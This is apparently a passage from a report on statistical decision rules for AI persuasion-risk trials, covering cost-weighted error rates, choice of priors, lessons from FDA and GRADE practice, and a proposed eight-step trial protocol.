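Even faultless trials would give a developer only an estimate and a standard error, and someone would still have to choose between releasing the model as it is and adding safeguards first. The usual shortcut is to run a significance test and treat a significant gain in persuasiveness as a warning and any other result as an all-clear. This is a bad way to decide, because the test doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake would be.

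### Why a significance test isn't a decision rule

Trial designers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false positive and a 10% to 20% chance of missing an effect of the size they planned for. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, objects that the theory of testing gives no reason to tolerate one error more than the other and leaves out how much each harms patients. In a safety trial, the convention allows the chance of missing a dangerous gain to be up to four times the chance of a false alarm, although a miss is presumably worse.

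Manski, an economist, gives the example of an early trial of two antiviral drugs for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The 95% confidence interval for the drugs' effect ran from a death rate 17.3 percentage points lower to one 5.7 points higher. Because neither this result nor the trial's main one was statistically significant, the researchers reported that they had observed no benefit, and American treatment guidelines described the findings as negative. Larger trials later found that the drugs didn't reduce deaths, but this one couldn't have shown that, because its data fitted a 10-point fall in the death rate slightly better than no change.

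### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost 1 unit, and that releasing a model above the threshold without safeguards costs 10. Correct decisions cost nothing extra. If "risk" is the probability that the model exceeds the threshold, then:

expected cost of adding safeguards = (1 − risk) × 1

expected cost of releasing without them = risk × 10

If a missed danger would do ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the expected harm of adding safeguards equals that of not adding them when the risk is 1/11, or about 9%. The developer should therefore add safeguards whenever the risk is higher than that. In general, the cut-off is the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from a false alarm and a missed danger. Manski derives an equivalent formula for a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively for a disease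 they may not have.

Now suppose the threshold is a gain of 0.10 standard deviations over the previous model, and a trial estimates a gain of 0.05. If every possible gain seemed equally plausible beforehand, which statisticians call a flat prior, the risk is:

risk = 1 − Φ((0.10 − 0.05) ÷ standard error)

A trial with 200 people per arm that doesn't use their first ratings has a standard error of 0.10. The risk that the threshold is crossed is then 31%, so the developer should add safeguards. With about 2,200 people per arm, the standard error is 0.03 and the risk is 5%, so the developer can release the model. A significance test would treat the two trials alike, since neither estimate differs significantly from zero.

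The decision here hardly depends on whether a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which people will disagree about. The small trial's result justifies safeguards if a miss is more than about 2.2 times as bad, while the large trial's result justifies them only if a miss is more than about 20 times as bad.

This calculation treats every miss as equally bad, whether the true gain is 0.11 or 0.40. If harm grows in proportion to the excess over the threshold, the small trial is even more worrying. Its risk of a miss is about 6 times that of the large trial, but its expected excess is 33 times as large because its imprecise estimate doesn't rule out very large gains.

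Unequal costs can also guide the choice of error rates before a trial begins. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, reviews a method for minimising the cost-weighted sum of the two errors. Let ω be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, and θ the effect to be detected divided by the standard error. The best error rates are:

false-alarm rate = Φ(−ln(ω) ÷ θ − θ ÷ 2)

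miss rate = Φ(ln(ω) ÷ θ − θ ÷ 2)

The table applies this to the large trial, assuming that the true gain is either 0 or 0.10 and that both are equally likely.

| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarms if there is no gain | Misses if the gain is 0.10 | False alarms + 10 × misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant gain, p below 0.005 | 0.25% | 30% | 3.00 |
| Significant gain, p below 0.05 | 2.5% | 8% | 0.87 |
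| Grieve's formula, ω = 0.1 | 16% | 0.9% | 0.26 |

The strictest rule, which requires a p-value below 0.005, does worst and would miss nearly a third of these dangerous gains if used for a safety decision. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this standard for new claims about AI's impact, which is sensible for a scientific paper because a false claim can mislead a young field.

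### When the prior decides

Few people believe that every possible gain is equally plausible. A developer might expect an update to change persuasiveness by about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, and so use a prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The shrinkage formula then moves the small trial's estimate from 0.05 to 0.01, and the risk falls from 31% to 2%, so the same data now support release.

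| Prior for the gain, in standard deviations | Risk before the trial | Risk after the small trial | Risk after the large trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Undefined | 31% | 5% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.05 | 2% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.10 | 16% | 14% | 3% |
| Centred on 0.05, standard deviation 0.05 | 16% | 13% | 3% |

After the large trial, the developer reaches the same decision under all four priors. After the small one, it can release the model only under the narrow prior centred on zero. With that prior, the small trial barely changes the estimated risk, so the developer had in effect decided before the trial began. It would have needed an estimate of about 0.20, twice the threshold, to add safeguards. If the true gain were 0.15, it would release the model without them 70% of the time.

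Medicine regulators have begun to write rules for such choices. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guide, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes trials that succeed if the probability of a large enough benefit exceeds a set level. Companies could choose that level by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They would have to fix and justify the prior in advance.

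The guide also describes "skeptical" priors, which treat very large effects as unlikely. They suit a drug when similar drugs have repeatedly failed. Such a prior is cautious in drug approval because the company has to show a benefit. In a persuasion trial, the developer hopes to find no gain, so a skeptical prior favors the result the developer wants. A cautious prior for AI safety therefore has to allow for large gains.

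Regulators could instead require any rule to keep the conventional false-positive rate. But Grieve shows that strictly controlling that rate means discarding all the prior information. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a commentary on the draft guide, the FDA would allow some trials to depart from the conventional rate if the company and the agency agreed beforehand.

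### Who should choose the costs and the prior?

A developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm, while much of the harm from a miss falls on other people. If the developer decides how much weight to give misses relative to false alarms, it will be tempted to give misses too little. A regulator may give them too much, because the public is more likely to blame it for a disaster than for a delayed product.

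Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes an approach from welfare economics in which values determine what counts as a good outcome and scientists estimate the consequences of each choice. On this view, a public body should decide how bad one error is relative to the other, and researchers should supply the prior.

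Google DeepMind argues in its framework that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, so very costly security measures aren't warranted. By the same reasoning, failing to detect that a model has crossed the threshold would be less harmful, provided the developer could notice the harm and withdraw the model in time. The developer couldn't withdraw the model after publishing its weights.

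Results from earlier models can help constrain the choice of prior. The 3.5-point gain between two versions of GPT-4o is about 0.14 standard deviations on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points. Under a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, a gain at least that large would have a probability of about 1 in 400, so a developer who wanted to use that prior would need a strong justification for it.

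If people can't agree on a prior, they can use a rule that doesn't need one. Manski favours minimising the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse a decision turns out, on average, than the best one available. In this example, regret is largest when the true gain is very close to the threshold. Just above it, the regret is 10 times the chance of releasing the model without safeguards, and just below it, 1 times the chance of adding them. The larger of these is as small as possible when the developer adds safeguards if:

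estimate > threshold − 1.34 × standard error

A flat prior gives exactly the same cut-off, so it is a reasonable default even for people who don't believe it. It also gives developers a reason to run larger trials, because a harmless update would trigger safeguards 63% of the time with 200 people per arm but only 2% of the time with 2,200. With the narrow prior centred on zero, by contrast, a developer could get almost any model released by running a small enough trial.

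### What AI testing can borrow from medicine

The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), another draft guide, explains how a company can win approval with more than one sound trial, or with one trial and confirmatory evidence. Two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (February 2026) that a single trial would be the default. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

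A chatbot may be out of date before a second trial finishes, so independent teams should instead confirm the testing method by repeating the protocol on whichever model is current. Prasad and Makary also count data on drugs of the same class as possible confirmatory evidence. Results from closely related models could count in the same way if the developer trained them similarly.

Requiring a second trial to confirm a result makes more sense when a developer wants to claim that a model is safe than when it is deciding whether to add safeguards. If each trial had 80% power, a developer that waited for a significant gain in both before adding safeguards would miss 36% of real gains, compared with 20% if it relied on one trial.

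Drug companies can also show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin, which works like one side of an equivalence test. The FDA warns that this result may mean that both drugs worked in the trial or that neither did. Two chatbots could likewise look equally persuasive because bored participants ignored both. Researchers could detect this by adding an arm that receives no persuasion. But even convincingly showing that a new model is no more persuasive than the old one doesn't show that the old one was safe.

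Medical reviewers often rate the certainty of evidence with GRADE, a system with four levels from high to very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, unpublished studies, or "indirectness", meaning that the trial's people, treatments or outcomes differ from those relevant to the decision. If a claim that a chatbot couldn't swing an election rested on panel members' ratings of public policies, reviewers would lower the rating for indirectness, however well the researchers ran the trial.

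GRADE separates certainty from the recommendation, so a panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence when a patient's life is at stake. Developers could easily do the same, admitting that the evidence of danger is weak and still adding safeguards. However, a GRADE rating isn't a probability, so it can't replace the risk in the 1/11 rule.

The best model for fast-changing products may be the platform trial, which keeps running while treatments enter and leave it. GBM AGILE, a platform trial for a type of brain cancer, uses data from control patients who joined at different times and adjusts statistically for changes over the years. A permanent persuasion trial could add each new chatbot as an arm without needing a new design.

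### Proposed standards for AI trials

Much of the recent work on standards comes from research on "human uplift", which is how much AI improves people's performance at a task such as planning a biological attack.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state what an uplift trial did and didn't have enough statistical power to show. It also warns that the control group may be exposed to AI anyway, through a search engine or by using a chatbot outside trial sessions. This is a small problem in a ten-minute persuasion trial, but in an eight-week one it could hide much of the effect.

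*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends choosing outcomes based on an explicit account of how harm would occur. It also notes that uplift studies don't yet have to give regulators a single go/no-go answer. That described the field fairly, but any company with a capability threshold eventually needs such an answer.

*Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 recommendations, including fixing the model version for the whole trial and stating exactly which people, tasks and period a result covers. It ranks openness in four levels: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the materials, having an outsider verify them, and repeating the work. Outside verification is important because a threshold depends on a study's numbers. In social and behavioural science research that the paper cites, 74% of reanalyses reached the original study's conclusion,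 but only 34% came close to its numbers. Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 recommendations makes AI trials more reliable.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical rule for deciding whether a model crosses a threshold. The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 people with limited technical training write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a pre-release model and others only ordinary web search. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

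The model counted as providing material uplift only if at least one score rose by 10% or more of its scale and the rise was significant after a Bonferroni correction. The same score had to pass both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a second test.

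A published rule that outsiders can check is better than the unpublished alert thresholds for manipulation. But each condition added to the rule makes it more likely that a real effect will be missed. In the biological part, 49 people had the model from the start and 90 worked without it. Even before the correction, a comparison of that size has 80% power only for effects of about half a standard deviation or more. A smaller gain could well matter when the harm is a mass-casualty attack.

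### How does an effect size translate into harm?

A threshold of 0.10 standard deviations is meaningless until someone connects it to an outcome people want to prevent, and making that connection is the weakest step in the procedure.

Suppose a regulator regards £500 million a year in losses from investment fraud as severe. Each victim loses £5,000, so that would take 100,000 additional victims. Ordinary scams succeed in 1% of conversations. If people's readiness to pay follows a bell curve, the necessary gain in persuasiveness depends on how many conversations the scammers hold:

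| Conversations a year | Success rate that adds 100,000 victims | Gain over ordinary scams, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11% | 1.10 |
| 10 million | 2% | 0.27 |
| 100 million | 1.1% | 0.04 |

A trial can estimate the persuasive effect, but it can't show which row of the table applies. The table also assumes that scammers would have held all these conversations without AI. If scammers can afford 10 million conversations only by using a chatbot, a 1% success rate produces 100,000 additional victims, which is a severe harm even if the chatbot is no more persuasive than a human scammer. A threshold based only on persuasiveness would miss this harm.

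Critics who say that standard deviations don't map onto harm are right about any threshold chosen because it is a round number. A gain of 0.10 standard deviations raises a 1% success rate to 1.3%, which is 30% more victims, but raises a 50% rate to 54%, which is 8% more. A shift in belief also may not change what people do, as with the requests for a financial adviser in the Gemini 3 Pro studies.

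A developer can answer much of this criticism by calculating the threshold backwards from the harm, as in the table. Fraud specialists can then dispute the number of conversations or the loss per victim separately. Manski distinguishes between imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, and gaps in knowledge that no sample size can fill. The reach of a future scam is one of those gaps. The developer should therefore calculate the risk at both the lowest plausible threshold and the most likely one, and hesitate to release a model that passes only one of them.

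### A protocol for persuasion trials

The following protocol combines these ideas. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Threshold.** A public body names the harm and sets the cost ratio, here 10 to 1. Specialists calculate that severe harm becomes likely if a model moves people 0.50 standard deviations more than a neutral chat does. They prefer an outcome close to the harm, such as money staked, to a rating of opinion.
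2. **Margin.** An older reference model has an effect of 0.30. The developer reserves another 0.10 for improvements that users could make after release, for example through better instructions. That leaves an allowable gain of 0.10 over the reference model.
3. **Comparison.** Each trial includes the new model, a stored copy of the reference model, and a neutral chat. The reference model stays the same from one release to the next.
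4. **Sample size.** The developer recruits about 700 people per arm for each subject tested, assuming that first ratings explain half of the variance.
5. **Stopping rule.** The analysts look at the data once halfway through and once at the end. They may clear the model at the halfway point only if the risk is below 1%. The developer may add safeguards at any time.
6. **Analysis.** Statisticians whom the developer doesn't employ receive the raw data and run a preregistered analysis. They report the risk under a flat prior and under at least one prior based on earlier models.
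7. **Reporting.** The developer publishes every arm, outcome and model version it tested, along with the threshold and the cost ratio.
8. **Expiry.** The result lapses after six months, or sooner if the developer retrains the model or gives it a new means of influence, such as a voice or a long-term memory.

With 700 people per arm, the standard error is about 0.038, so the developer would add safeguards if the estimated gain exceeded about 0.05. A harmless update would pass 90% of the time. A model at the threshold would pass about 9% of the time, and a model with a gain of 0.15 would pass less than 1% of the time. Checking the results halfway through the trial adds at most 1 percentage point to the chance that a model at the threshold passes.

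Choosing a trial's size based on the harm its mistakes would do can considerably reduce the number of participants. Manski describes a skin cancer trial that enrolled 1,939 patients. Its designers accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which is an expected loss of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep the expected loss that low. The reduction is smaller for a persuasion trial in which a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. That trial needs 700 people per arm, compared with 785 for a conventional test with 80% power.

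The expiry date is needed even if the model never changes, because scammers find better ways to use it and the public may become warier or more trusting. Six months is a guess that a regulator could adjust after seeing how quickly results change in repeated tests of the reference model.

### Can such trials be ethical and fast enough?

Researchers cannot ethically let a chatbot defraud participants of their savings to see whether it works. Gupta and colleagues faced the same limit, which they call an irreducible property of this research. Nobody could carry out the attack plans, so their experts could only judge how likely each plan was to succeed.

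Medicine partly addresses this problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about, such as a laboratory result that predicts survival. Medical researchers can check a surrogate against trials that also recorded deaths. Persuasion researchers can't do that for severe harm, but they can test whether models that change beliefs more also get people to stake more of a small bonus, and whether people who stake it readily are more likely to have lost money to real scams. The final step to severe harm will remain a matter of judgment, which is a reason to use a wide safety margin and track incidents after release. Skipping the trial would expose the public to the same model without consent or a correction afterwards.

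The objection that trials are too slow is stronger. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that AI develops faster than conventional experiments can follow. Testing three topics with 2,100 people each would take 6,300 participants, slightly fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for their four trials against human persuaders. Researchers can complete most of the preparation, including the harm calculation, ethical approval and the analysis plan, before the new model exists. A permanent platform trial would save more time. But no two-week trial can measure how a companion chatbot influences someone over a year.

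A developer that can't wait for new data can still apply the 1/11 rule, using the risk implied by the prior. If gains typically vary by 0.10 standard deviations around zero, the risk before a trial is 16%. That is above 1/11, or about 9%, so the developer should release the model with safeguards and remove them only if trial results bring the risk below 9%.
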